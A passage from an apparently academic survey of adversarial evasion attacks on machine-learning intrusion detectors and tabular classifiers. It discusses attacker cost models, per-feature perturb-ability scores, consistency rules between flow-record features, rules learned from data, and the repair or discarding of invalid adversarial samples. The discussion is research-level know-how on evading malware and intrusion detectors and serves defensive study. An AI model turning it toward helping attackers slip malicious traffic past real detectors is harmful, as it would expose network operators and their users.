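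Chen and colleagues used their cost ratings to train detectors of spam links on Twitter. The total cost of evading their best model was 10.6 times that of evading an ordinary model. The attacker in this test knew the model fully and used an exact method to find the lowest-cost evasive vector, so a weak search does not explain the result. But the researchers assigned the costs themselves, and a real spammer's costs may differ.

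Erdemir and colleagues instead derived weights from data. Some of their versions allow larger changes to features that matter more to the classification. This is useful for training, but it describes where the classifier is sensitive, not what a change costs the attacker. Another version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations:

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε

Σ is a table of how the features vary together in real data. If two features usually rise together, raising both is penalized less than raising one and lowering the other. This accounts for relationships between features, but it only penalizes unusual combinations more heavily and does not rule out impossible ones.

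A detector trained with this distance resisted 92.9% of attacks that added, removed and swapped parts of real PDF malware. The figure was 87.4% with uniform training and 11.1% with ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99.5% with ordinary training to about 97.8% and 97.6% for the two adversarially trained models. Most of the improvement in resistance therefore came from using adversarial samples of either kind, with a smaller gain from the better distance.

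Cost models with a single fixed budget also do not fit attackers whose rewards vary, because a criminal will spend more on evasion when the expected payoff is larger. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) found that training against an attacker with a fixed budget could be a poor defence against attackers who weigh cost against reward.

### Flow features the sender does not control

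Flow records describe traffic in both directions, and the endpoint that replies determines the size, number and timing of its own packets. Someone attacking a web server can send larger requests but cannot directly set the average size of the server's replies. The attacker can still influence the replies indirectly, since more requests usually bring more replies. The attacker has far more control when malware inside a network communicates with a server that the attacker also runs.

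Other features summarise several connections. UNSW-NB15, a public intrusion detection dataset, records how many of the last 100 connections involved the same destination address. Both the attacker's traffic and other users' traffic affect this count.

Protocol numbers pose a different problem because they are labels. In internet traffic, 6 means TCP and 17 means UDP. A gradient-based attack might change 6 to 6.4, which means nothing, or to 7, which identifies an unrelated protocol. Engineers often replace the number with a yes-or-no feature for each protocol, but an attack might still set the UDP feature to 0.3, which is just as meaningless. A real switch from TCP to UDP changes the TCP feature from 1 to 0 and the UDP feature from 0 to 1.

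The number of packets with a given TCP flag can also change only in whole steps, because a packet either carries the flag or does not. A small distance bound can exclude every real change to such a feature while allowing many fractional changes that no packet could produce. Real changes may also defeat the attack, since traffic that switches protocol or destination port may no longer reach the service the attacker wants to exploit.

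### The Perturb-ability Score

elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, combine several of these considerations into one number per feature. The score runs from 0, for features that an attacker can hardly change without breaking the attack or the connection, to 1, for features that are easy to change. It has five components:

| Component | Value |
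|---|---|
| Role in the connection | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and fields such as the service; otherwise 1 |
| Number of possible values | 0.5 for two values, rising evenly to 1 for 255 or more; 0 if the value never varies |
| Number of correlated features, c | 0.5 + 0.5/2ᶜ |
| Access | 0 for reply or multi-connection features unrelated to what the sender controls; 0.5 if correlated with several sender features; otherwise 1 |
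| Dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 for features such as means and standard deviations; otherwise 1 |

The total is the geometric mean:

score = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅)^(1/5)

A feature's score is zero if any of its five components is zero. For example, the mean size of the packets sent would score (1 × 1 × 0.625 × 1 × 0.5)^(1/5), or about 0.79, if it had many possible values and two correlated features. Features that score 0 are in the low class, those that score at least 0.87 are in the high class, and the rest are in the medium class. The 0.87 threshold is the score of a feature with one component at 0.5 and the others at 1.

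In UNSW-NB15, 25 of the 47 features were low, 4 medium and 18 high. In a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 38 of the 88 features were low, 19 medium and 31 high. elShehaby and Matrawy then trained four types of detector on only the low features, after removing some that would not generalise, such as flow identifiers. Detection hardly changed. On UNSW-NB15, the F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) were 0.954 to 0.961 with all features and 0.954 to 0.959 with only the low ones. On the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, they stayed above 0.998.

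They tested evasion on a third dataset, of recorded malware traffic, using a published attack that adds a few random bytes to packets without any knowledge of the detector. Before the defence, it succeeded against two of the four detectors:

| Detector | TCP padding | UDP padding | Either, low features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 22.5% | 39.4% | 0% |
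| Random forest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 38.4% | 0% |

Another defence keeps the trained detector but replaces the high and medium features with typical values at run time. This also cut the success rate to zero for the padding attack and for two feature-space attacks on UNSW-NB15, which had succeeded 19.8% and 59.7% of the time. But it can severely weaken detection. On the malware traffic, the support vector machine caught only 31% of the malicious flows, so its F1 score fell from 0.985 to 0.442. Further adjustments raised the score to 0.82.

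The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the defended detectors no longer use the features that padding easily changes. Padding mainly changes packet sizes and byte totals, so the test shows that an attack fails when the detector ignores the features the attack alters. Two of the detectors resisted the padding even without the defense, so their results could not show whether the defense helps. A harder test would give the attacker knowledge of the remaining features and time to find ways of influencing them. Sheatsley and colleagues reached 50% success in feature space by altering five randomly chosen features, so a few mistakes in the scoring could matter. elShehaby and Matrawy predict that attackers will be left with fewer than five features they can change.

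The classification relies on the judgment of elShehaby and Matrawy, who chose the thresholds and used their own knowledge of networks to work out which features published attacks would affect. Some of the rules are debatable. Ports score zero, although a sender can often choose its own source port without disrupting the connection. Replies count as inaccessible unless they correlate with something the sender controls, but when malware communicates with the attacker's own server, the attacker controls the replies too.

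It is also unclear whether the remaining features would work as well on another network. The detectors used the destination's region and the application associated with its port, which may partly reflect where the attacks in a particular dataset happened to go. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge this risk of false associations and tried to reduce it by not using raw addresses as numbers, but their detection tests used training and test data from the same datasets.

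### A mean of 450

The score reflects how many features are correlated with a given feature, but not which combinations of values are possible. The other limits have a similar gap. Suppose an experimenter edits the four-packet record by raising the mean from 250 bytes to 450 and leaving the maximum at 400. No flow can produce this record, because the mean packet size can't exceed the maximum. The table compares this edit with a real change, in which the last packet is enlarged to 500 bytes. The settings are invented, and relative changes are fractions of each feature's original value.

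| Limit | Setting | Mean of 450 alone | Larger last packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | Euclidean distance of relative changes at most 0.85 | allowed (0.80) | excluded (0.87) |
| Number of features | at most 4 | allowed (1) | excluded (5) |
| Ranges | no feature may fall below half or rise above double its value | allowed | allowed |
| Add-only | no feature may fall | allowed | allowed |
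| Fixed features | packet count and minimum stay the same | allowed | allowed |
| Weighted cost | relative changes add up to at most 1, with equal weights | allowed (0.80) | excluded (1.52) |

All six limits allow the impossible record, and three of them exclude the real one. Stricter limits would not solve the problem. Capping the mean at 400 would exclude the impossible record, but also a genuine flow of four 450-byte packets. Whether a mean of 450 is possible depends on the maximum in the same record, so a limit on the mean alone cannot distinguish possible records from impossible ones.

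## Consistency rules between features

A consistency rule is a condition that relates two or more features of the same input and holds because of how programs or networks work. An experimenter needs such a rule to reject a flow record whose mean packet size is 450 bytes but whose maximum is 400. Flow records have many consistency rules because dozens of their features summarise the same few packets.

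### Four kinds of rule

Equalities state that two calculations must give the same result:

total bytes = packet count × mean packet size

variance = (standard deviation)²

bytes per second = total bytes / duration

Zaro tested eight equalities, including the one for bytes per second, on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public intrusion detection dataset. Every unaltered test flow satisfied all eight. Some equalities are trivial. For example, Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, found that the original CIC-IDS2017 files list the mean packet size twice under different names. An attack that edits only one copy produces a contradiction.

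Ordering rules are looser, since they only limit a value to a range. For example, the mean must lie between the minimum and the maximum. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) also requires the standard deviation to be no larger than the maximum minus the minimum.

Conditional rules apply only to some records. For example, if a flow does not use TCP, its TCP flag features must be zero. A TCP flow passes this rule whatever its flags are.

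The remaining rules cover absent data. If a server never replies, the feature vector still has a position for the size of the smallest reply, and the software has to put something there. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Espindola, Santin and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which 13 features that describe replies must all be zero when there were none. Zero is a code for "no replies" here, since no IP packet is 0 bytes long. If there were replies, their minimum, mean and maximum must be in the right order. This is another conditional rule, but the software's designers chose zero and could have used a blank or −1.

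Espindola and colleagues use the number of reply packets in the original record, which the classifier does not receive, to choose between these two rules. An edited record that shows replies when the original had none therefore fails, even if its 13 values agree with one another.

### How the rules fit with other constraints

Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, sort the constraints on altered traffic into four categories:

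| Category | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutability | Some features keep their original values | The protocol stays the same, while the duration may change |
| Value | Each feature takes a permitted value | A packet's time-to-live field cannot hold more than 255 |
| Dependency | Relationships between features survive the change | The mean gap between packets still fits the duration |
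| Distribution | A feature's mean and standard deviation stay close to those in the original data | Altered flows have ordinary packet sizes |

Most consistency rules are dependency constraints. One exception is the rule that exactly one of the yes-or-no protocol features must be 1. Alhussien and colleagues treat this as a value constraint because they count the protocol as a single feature, although the rule relates several features in the vector.

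The dependency category also includes relationships that are only approximate. If one feature z roughly follows another feature h in the data, Alhussien and colleagues want the altered records to preserve the fitted line

z = hβ + ε

where β is the slope and ε the error. Genuine records scatter around this line, so a record far from it is unusual but may be real. The equality between total bytes and count times mean has no error term, and a clear mismatch means that either the record is false or the software miscalculated.

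Distribution constraints differ more fundamentally because they describe a collection of records. A thousand altered flows could have the right average packet size even if the features within each flow were inconsistent with one another. These constraints are meant to make the altered traffic look ordinary.

*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a scheme that separates features an attacker can change freely from those that depend on other features, which the experimenter must recalculate after each change. This works well for equalities, such as variance being the square of the standard deviation. But some changes do not determine the rest of the record. A maximum of 500 bytes in the four-packet example could come from a larger last packet or from a fifth packet, so the experimenter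 has to decide what happened to the packets before recalculating the other features.

### Checking the four-packet flow

The example flow has packets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 bytes, which give a mean of 250, a variance of 12,500 and a standard deviation of about 111.8. The table shows three checks on this record, on a real alteration, and on three records in which an experimenter edited a single value.

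| Record | Total = count × mean | Minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum | Variance = (standard deviation)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | passes (1,000 = 4 × 250) | passes | passes |
| Last packet enlarged to 500 | passes (1,100 = 4 × 275) | passes | passes |
| Only the mean changed, to 450 | fails (4 × 450 = 1,800) | fails (450 > 400) | passes |
| Only the mean changed, to 350 | fails (4 × 350 = 1,400) | passes | passes |
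| Only the maximum changed, to 500 | passes | passes | passes |

Changing only the mean to 450 breaks two of the three rules. The variance check still passes because it does not involve the mean. A mean of 350 is less obviously wrong, and an experimenter who checked only the ordering would accept it.

The last row, the impossible record discussed earlier, passes all three checks. The limit on the standard deviation used by El-Mahmoud and colleagues does not catch it either, since 111.8 is well below 500 − 100. A stricter rule does:

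variance ≥ ((maximum − mean)² + (mean − minimum)²) / count

The right-hand side is the amount that the smallest and largest packets alone contribute, so the rule holds for any flow where those two packets differ in size. This amount is 11,250 for the original flow, which passes, and 21,250 for the edited record, which fails.

Even this rule misses some impossible records, because packet sizes are whole numbers of bytes. Suppose a flow has 4 packets totalling 1,000 bytes, with a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 400. The two middle packets must then total 500 bytes. Sizes of 200 and 300 give a variance of 12,500, and the next possible pair, 199 and 301, gives 12,550.5. No flow with these other values can have a variance of 12,501, but a record with that variance and a matching standard deviation passes every check so far. This hardly matters in practice, because a record so close to a genuine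 one would usually get nearly the same score. Failing to catch the maximum of 500 is more serious, because a classifier may score the nearest real flows quite differently.

Published lists of checks have larger gaps. Espindola and colleagues used eight checks, seven of which concern packet sizes and byte totals. Only the rule for flows without replies uses timing features. If a flow did receive replies, a record whose mean time between replies exceeds the maximum would pass all eight checks. Espindola and colleagues state that passing means only that their checks found no contradiction.

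### Rules for all traffic and rules for one attack

The rules so far apply to any flow, harmless or malicious. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) calls these domain constraints and distinguishes them from class-specific constraints, which come from the characteristics of one type of traffic. Either kind can restrict a single feature or the relationship between several.

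They illustrate the difference with two attacks designed for images, JSMA and OnePixel, which are meant to change as few features as possible. In one test, JSMA altered the record of a flow from a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to make a service unavailable. The original flow used TCP, but the altered record showed both TCP and ICMP, a protocol for error and control messages. One flow cannot use both, so the record breaks a domain constraint regardless of the traffic's purpose.

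Another test used Slowloris, an attack that opens many connections to a web server and keeps them open for as long as possible. JSMA added a FIN flag, with which an endpoint signals that it has finished sending, and OnePixel added an RST flag, which aborts the connection. Both flags are normal in TCP traffic, but an attacker who closes the connections defeats the purpose of Slowloris. Vitorino and colleagues therefore reject both records for breaking class-specific constraints. (The JSMA record also listed two destination ports for one flow, which breaks a domain constraint.)

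The objection to the flags is weaker than the objection to two protocols, because a server can also close a connection, so a flag that ends it does not prove that the attack failed. The rule also does not transfer to other attacks. Rosay and colleagues describe port scans as many short flows that end in a reset, so a rule against RST flags would reject typical port scans. Writing class-specific rules requires knowing which attack each record represents and how that attack works.

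Vitorino and colleagues also propose their own method for altering records, A2PM. It keeps the protocol and port fixed, limits numerical features to ranges observed for the same attack, and replaces other categories only with combinations already seen in that attack's traffic. (The next section covers rules inferred from data.) They judged its version of the Slowloris record both valid and consistent with the attack. The numbers they report do not support the first part of that judgment:

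| Feature | Original | Altered by A2PM |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 109.03 seconds | 119.05 seconds |
| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |
| Mean gap between packets | 13.6 seconds | 19.37 seconds |

In the original record, multiplying the duration (109.03 seconds) by the packet rate (0.0825 per second) gives nine packets. Nine packets have eight gaps, and 109.03 / 8 is about 13.6 seconds, which matches the recorded mean gap. In the altered record, the duration and packet rate imply 5.1 packets, while the duration and mean gap imply 7.1. These counts should be equal whole numbers. A2PM adjusted each numerical feature within a plausible range but did not preserve the equalities that connect them. This is one randomly chosen record, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

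### Three meanings of "valid"

Researchers often call an altered record "valid" or "realistic" without specifying what they tested. Software that explains a classifier's decisions alters a record many times and measures how the score changes, but some of the altered records may be impossible. El-Mahmoud and colleagues, who work on such software, needed more exact terms and defined three separate properties.

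A record x is rule-valid if it passes every rule in a stated list R:

r(x) = 1 for every rule r in R

It is support-consistent if it resembles observed data. This requires a reference dataset D, a score s that measures how plausible the record is given that data, and a threshold τ:

s(x) ≥ τ

The comparison may be limited to a context, such as flows that use the same protocol. A record can be support-consistent with one dataset but not with another.

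Finally, x is reconstructable if some real event z produces it through feature extraction φ, including any later processing:

x = φ(z)

Here z must be traffic that a stated parser, simulator or other test accepts. El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not assume that any of these properties implies another in practice. They enforced only rule validity in their experiments, and did not publish the exact rules for each dataset.

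The examples above show that a record can have one of these properties without another. The four-packet record in which only the maximum was changed is rule-valid under the three checks in the table, but it is not reconstructable. The Slowloris record from A2PM resembles observed data if the test only checks that each numerical feature lies in the range seen for that attack, but no flow could produce it. A stricter test that compared combinations of features might have rejected it.

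A record can also be reconstructable without resembling the reference data. If the reference dataset contains no port scans, a real port scan may look very unusual, but rejecting it as unrealistic would be a mistake because someone sent that traffic. A resemblance test can show whether traffic would stand out on a particular network, but it can also exclude the new attacks that defenders worry about.

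These distinctions affect what experimenters can claim. Alhussien and colleagues argue that their constraints also apply to attacks on real traffic because they maintain the semantic and statistical characteristics of network data. The constraints may well help an attacker choose a target feature vector, but satisfying them does not solve the inverse feature-mapping problem of finding traffic that produces that vector. Their regression and distribution constraints do not test whether such traffic exists.

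### Records that pass but carry no attack

A reconstructable record may still not be realizable as an attack, which also requires that the attacker can produce the traffic and that the traffic still achieves its malicious purpose. This cannot be determined from the record alone, because flows with different contents can have the same feature vector. If an attacker replaced an exploit with meaningless bytes and the sizes, timings and headers of all the traffic stayed the same, both versions would pass every consistency rule.

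*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examined the traffic behind the public dataset CIC-IDS2017. The dataset's creators had labelled flows as attacks by address and time of day, without checking their contents. Many flows labelled as web attacks carried no data from the attacker to the server, so no attack took place within them. Much of the traffic labelled as botnet traffic consisted of failed or empty connections.

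Engelen and colleagues also found a fault in the software for a denial-of-service attack called Hulk. According to their analysis, the attack should make the server hold each connection open for about two minutes, but this version sent a request to close it. They concluded that the attack was ineffective.

All of these flows crossed a real network, so their records are reconstructable by definition. An experimenter who altered one of them within every rule and evaded the detector would not have shown that an attack can evade it, because the original flow contained no attack. Checking whether a flow works as an attack requires examining the real traffic and its effect on the target, as in the tests of preserved semantics described earlier.

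### Why genuine records can fail

Rounding is the simplest cause. The standard deviation in the four-packet example is 111.80339…, and its square is exactly 12,500. If software stores it as 111.8, the square is 12,499.24, and a check for exact equality fails. Espindola and colleagues therefore allow a small discrepancy. A check fails only if

discrepancy > 0.001 + 0.00001 × scale

where the scale is the largest value in the comparison, or 1 if all the values are smaller. For a variance of 12,500 the allowance is 0.126. The rounded value misses by 0.76 and still fails, while 111.803 misses by only 0.09 and passes. A wider allowance would accept the rounded value but also let through more false records.

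Other failures come from the exporter, the software that turns packets into flow records. Rosay and colleagues found 23 errors in the feature calculations of a 2021 version of CICFlowMeter. One error was counting the first packet of each flow twice in the mean, standard deviation and total of packet lengths. For the example flow, this would give a total of 1,100 and a mean of 1,100 / 5 = 220. If the packet count is correctly recorded as 4, count times mean is 880 rather than 1,100, so a genuine flow fails the check.

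The same version discarded the fractional part of some divisions, so a flow with three replies to four sent packets got a ratio of 0 instead of 0.75. It also swapped the counts of SYN and PSH flags and sometimes labelled ICMP packets as TCP. These errors can make a flow wrongly pass or fail rules about flags and protocols.

Exporters also differ in where they end a flow. A TCP connection normally closes only after both sides have sent a FIN flag, but Engelen and colleagues found that CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first one. The leftover packets became separate records, which made up 25.9% of the dataset. Requiring every TCP flow to include the opening SYN flag is sensible for complete connections, but would reject leftover records like these. *ConCap* (2025), a paper on generating network traffic for research, notes that CICFlowMeter and another exporter, Argus, use different logic to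 create flow records. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) attributes differences in how datasets represent network activity to the way each tool groups packets and calculates features.

Missing values can break a consistency rule even when its arithmetic is correct. In *Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection by Machine Learning* (2021), a case study of traffic on an institution's network, some of the software could extract features only from TCP connections, so UDP and ICMP flows had blanks for those features. A rule that expects zeros would fail on these blanks. Filling them in can be worse. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replace missing values with the feature's median, which could give a UDP flow a nonzero value for a feature that exists only in TCP.

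Sometimes the rule itself is wrong and rejects valid traffic. Alhussien and colleagues define the average time between packets as the duration divided by the number of packets, but CICFlowMeter divides by the number of gaps, which is one less. The original Slowloris record has nine packets over 109.03 seconds and a recorded average of 13.6 seconds. The rule gives 12.1 seconds, so the genuine record fails. Alhussien and colleagues also give DNS over TCP as an example of invalid traffic. Most DNS queries, which look up internet addresses, use UDP, but long answers often travel over TCP.

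Experimenters can catch many of these problems by first running the rules on unaltered records. When Espindola and colleagues did this, all 4,937 records passed, but the records came from one kind of attack on one day and were processed by one exporter, so the same rules may not suit another dataset. If unaltered records do fail, experimenters can count only the failures that an alteration introduces, as Espindola and colleagues do, but a check that the original record already fails can't be used to test the altered version.

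## Learning consistency rules from data and enforcing them

The hand-written rules in the previous section had gaps, and a few rejected genuine traffic. Some researchers instead used software to infer the rules from recorded data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, found that 28 accounted for relationships between features. Of these, 19 enforced explicit rules, which experts wrote in 14 studies and software extracted from data in the other five.

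### What experts and data each miss

An expert on an exporter can write "total bytes = packet count × mean packet size" in one line, and the rule also holds for traffic not yet recorded. But experts tend to write few rules. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), which compares intrusion detectors, uses four: values cannot be negative, packet and byte counts must be whole numbers, categories such as the protocol stay fixed, and retransmitted bytes cannot exceed total bytes. Only the last rule relates two features. The paper acknowledges that a record can satisfy all four and still be impossible for a real attacker to produce.

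*Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) points out that protocol standards don't fill the gap, because they usually describe one protocol at a time. The paper's software, NetNomos, learns rules from network data. The researchers use these rules to generate synthetic traffic and fill in missing measurements. In 24 hours, NetNomos found 1,203 rules in flow records from an enterprise network. A language model then discarded 1,150 of them as meaningless. A rule can hold throughout a dataset by coincidence. For example, a server's outgoing traffic might always exceed the retransmitted traffic in both directions combined, although nothing requires this. In tests on rules of known quality, the language model also wrongly discarded about a quarter or more of the meaningful ones.

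Other rules hold only on the network where the data was recorded. In the enterprise data, flows to public addresses always start from private ones, because the recording point was behind the network's gateway. This rule helps generate realistic copies of that dataset, but in an evasion experiment it could reject traffic that an attacker can easily send on other networks.

### Learning by elimination

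The 2020 attack by Sheatsley and colleagues relied on experts to identify the rules, which the group later described as a weakness. In 2021, the group used an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984 to learn the rules from data. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a chosen form, deletes any rule that even one observed record breaks, and keeps the rest. It doesn't need examples of impossible records, which datasets don't contain.

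Their smallest example has two features, a and b, each true or false. Each of the four candidate rules forbids one combination of values. The data consist of two records, (false, false) and (true, true).

| Candidate rule | Combination it forbids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a is true or b is true | (false, false) | deleted by the first record |
| a is true or b is false | (false, true) | kept |
| a is false or b is true | (true, false) | kept |
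| a is false or b is false | (true, true) | deleted by the second record |

The two remaining rules forbid both combinations in which the features differ, so together they state that a = b.

This conclusion could be wrong. If (true, false) is possible but rare, the dataset may not include it, and the learning algorithm would then keep the rule that forbids it. Errors in the data can also make the algorithm discard a correct rule. For example, if an exporter mistakenly records a TCP flag for one UDP flow, the algorithm discards the rule that forbids TCP flags in UDP flows.

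Features with more than two values work in a similar way. The method could learn from records of protocols and services that SSH, used for remote logins, runs only over TCP, while DNS runs over either TCP or UDP. The software first groups numerical values into ranges and treats each range as a category. If mean packet sizes from 200 to 400 bytes fall into one range, for example, the software cannot distinguish the four-packet flow's true mean of 250 from an edited mean of 350. It therefore cannot learn an exact equality such as total bytes = packet count × mean.

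Each added feature also multiplies the number of candidate rules. To keep that number manageable, Sheatsley and colleagues reduced NSL-KDD, an intrusion detection dataset derived from 1999 data, from 41 features to 11, and a phishing dataset from 48 to 10. The software learned 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for phishing. However, the reduction removed features that repeated information in others, and consistency rules are most likely to connect such features. The 11 remaining NSL-KDD features do not include the protocol, so the software could not have learned that TCP flags never appear in UDP flows, which is the paper's first example of a domain constraint.

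Sheatsley and colleagues found some rules that experts would recognise. For example, a connection that the other side refuses during setup has a byte count of zero, because NSL-KDD counts bytes only after setup. But the software also learned a pattern that came almost entirely from probe attacks, in which an intruder looks for available services. That pattern describes how the recorded attackers behaved, and another attacker might behave differently.

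### Why strict rules memorise the data

The method's setting for the number of values each candidate rule lists per feature controls how strict the learned rules are. A record passes a rule if it has at least one of the listed values. For example, suppose one feature can be A, B, C or D and another can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The data contain only four of the 16 possible combinations: (A, 4), (B, 4), (C, 4) and (D, 1).

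When each rule names one value per feature, a typical rule is "the first feature is D or the second is 4". It forbids the nine combinations of A, B or C with 1, 2 or 3. None of these appears in the data, so the software keeps the rule. It deletes every other rule of this size because each forbids at least one observed record.

With three values per feature, each rule forbids exactly one combination, and a rule is deleted only if a record contains the combination it forbids. All 12 combinations missing from the data therefore remain forbidden.

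| Values listed per feature | Combinations accepted | Combinations rejected | Accepted but never observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | (D, 2), (D, 3), (D, 4) |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | (D, 4) |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | none |

Sheatsley and colleagues proved that, in general, a record rejected at one setting is also rejected at every stricter setting. A rejected record breaks some learned rule. Adding one more value per feature to that rule, each a value the record does not have, produces a longer rule that the record still breaks. The longer rule also survives elimination, because every observed record that passed the shorter rule passes the longer one too.

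At the strictest setting, the rules accept only records that appear in the data. If the data are free of errors, they never accept an impossible record, a property called soundness. But they also reject every genuine record missing from the dataset, so they have only memorised the data. The loosest rules generalise to new records but also accept some impossible ones. If D can really occur only with 1, the loosest rules in the example wrongly accept three combinations.

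Even the loosest rules can be too strict, because they also reject (A, 1) if it is genuine but rare. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned the loosest rules from training data alone, the rules rejected 1.7% of genuine NSL-KDD test records and 0.45% of genuine phishing records.

### The least constrained attacker

Sheatsley and colleagues ran their attacks under the loosest rules the method allows, which give the attacker the most freedom. They call this attacker the worst case, meaning the worst for the defender. If attacks still fail, unnecessarily strict rules can't be the reason. The strictest rules would force an attacker to submit exact copies of known records, so evasion could succeed only where the classifier already made mistakes, and almost any accurate classifier would look robust.

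However, a real attacker may have more freedom than the learned rules allow, because the rules can forbid records that are possible but missing from the data. The experiment also required each altered feature to stay within the values already seen for the record's class, such as a particular type of attack. This was meant to preserve the malicious behaviour, but it excludes attackers who achieve the same result in a new way.

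### CaFA and rules from database research

Database researchers have long searched for such rules, which they call integrity constraints, to find faulty entries. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2024) uses a type called denial constraints, each of which lists conditions that cannot all be true together. For example, a web page cannot have 100% of its links empty while 20% lead to other sites.

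CaFA's rules compare a record with a reference record from the training data. In an invented example, the reference is a flow of four 400-byte packets, so its mean and maximum packet sizes are both 400. The rule could be that no record may have a higher mean than the reference unless it also has a higher maximum. This correctly rejects an impossible record with a mean of 450 and a maximum of 400. But it misses an impossible record with a mean of 350 and a maximum of 300, so CaFA needs other references to cover such cases. A badly chosen reference makes the rule reject genuine records. If the reference were instead a four-packet flow with a mean of 250 and a maximum of 400, a genuine flow with a mean of 300 and the same maximum would fail. CaFA therefore gives priority to references for which the training data rarely break the rule.

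The software also tolerates a violation rate of up to 1% when it learns a rule, so a few faulty records don't cause it to discard a useful rule. It uses numerical values directly instead of grouping them into ranges. But to save computing time, Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed each condition to compare only the same feature in two records. Approximating an equality such as total bytes = packet count × mean packet size would therefore take many separate rules.

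They measured the quality of the learned rules on data about a bank's marketing calls. They counted how many genuine test records satisfied the learned rules, then altered records to break one of four expert-written rules and counted how many of these the learned rules rejected.

| Learned rules | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Altered records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination, loosest setting | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
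| CaFA, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| CaFA, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| CaFA, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The same trade-off appears here, with the loosest elimination rules missing most violations and the largest CaFA set rejecting most genuine records. The chosen set is a compromise, but it still rejects more than one in ten genuine records.

The expert rules are an imperfect standard. One of them requires every student to be single and no older than 35. Although 99.8% of the bank's records satisfy this rule, a married student is unusual but possible.

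Other researchers have since adopted this approach. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA and gives the same reason for learning the rules from data: relationships between features are hard to specify by hand.

### Discarding, moving or staying valid

Once experimenters have a set of rules, they can run an attack without the rules and then either discard the invalid samples or move them to nearby valid points, or they can enforce the rules throughout the search.

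CaFA moves its samples. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested it on three datasets: 10,000 websites for phishing detection, 45,000 of the bank's clients, and 32,500 people classified by income. None contains network traffic. They report the feasible success rate, the share of all test records that the classifier gets wrong after alteration and that also pass the learned rules. This differs from the attack success rate used earlier, because it includes records that the classifier already got wrong and, in the phishing data, legitimate websites. Their results against a neural network show how much the use of the rules matters:

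| Dataset | Rules ignored | Invalid samples discarded | Invalid samples moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.0% | 47.4% | 58.5% |
| Bank | 78.1% | 16.0% | 27.3% |
| Income | 87.5% | 20.4% | 32.4% |

The attacker had full knowledge of the network in every case.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on whether discarded samples stay in the total. The table keeps them and counts each as a failed attack. In the phishing data, 49.6% of the samples passed the rules and nearly all of those were misclassified, so removing the discarded samples raises the rate from 47.4% to 47.4/49.6, or about 96%. The bank rate becomes about 99%. A paper that reports only the percentage can therefore make the same attack look weak or almost unbeatable.

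Moving invalid samples so that they pass the rules saves some attacks that would count as failures if the samples were discarded, but it can also cause the classifier to label a sample correctly again. On the phishing data, moving raised the share of samples that passed the rules from 49.6% to 93.3%, but lowered the share that the classifier got wrong from 94.0% to 63.5%. The result also depends on how many features may change. Sheatsley and colleagues allowed this step to change at most 20% of the features and counted any sample that remained invalid as correctly classified. CaFA allows up to half of the features to change.

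The repaired record may also not be the nearest one that satisfies the rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues apply their repairs in a fixed order, and note that the result can be further from the original record than the attack's distance limit allows.

Repairing altered flows to satisfy simple equalities may reduce evasion very little. Zaro found that at least 74% of the altered flows broke one of the eight equalities tested. If these counted as failures, at most 26% of the altered flows could evade detection. After Zaro repaired them, the small neural network from the first section missed 79.3% under the black-box search, down from 81.3%, so most of the evasion did not depend on the broken equalities. The repaired flows may still have been impossible for other reasons, since the repair covered only those eight equalities.

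Enforcing the rules from the start should in principle give the highest valid success rate, because a complete search of the valid points within the same limits would also find any evasive sample that comes from discarding invalid samples or moving them to valid points. But real searches are incomplete. When Sheatsley and colleagues enforced their rules at every step, some inputs were stuck on small islands of valid points surrounded by invalid ones, and the attack could not reach any evasive points on other islands. A low success rate from such an attack may therefore mean only that the search got stuck.

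Some methods avoid this by changing related features together, as FENCE does (discussed in a later section), or by penalising broken rules without forbidding them. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested MoEvA2, an attack of the second type, with and without the penalty. The penalty raised its feasible success rate from 38.7% to 43.5% on the phishing data, but only from 8.4% to 8.8% on the bank data. A penalty also doesn't guarantee valid samples, and on the bank data the share that passed the rules fell from 66.4% to 47.5%.

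### Stronger attacks and better rules

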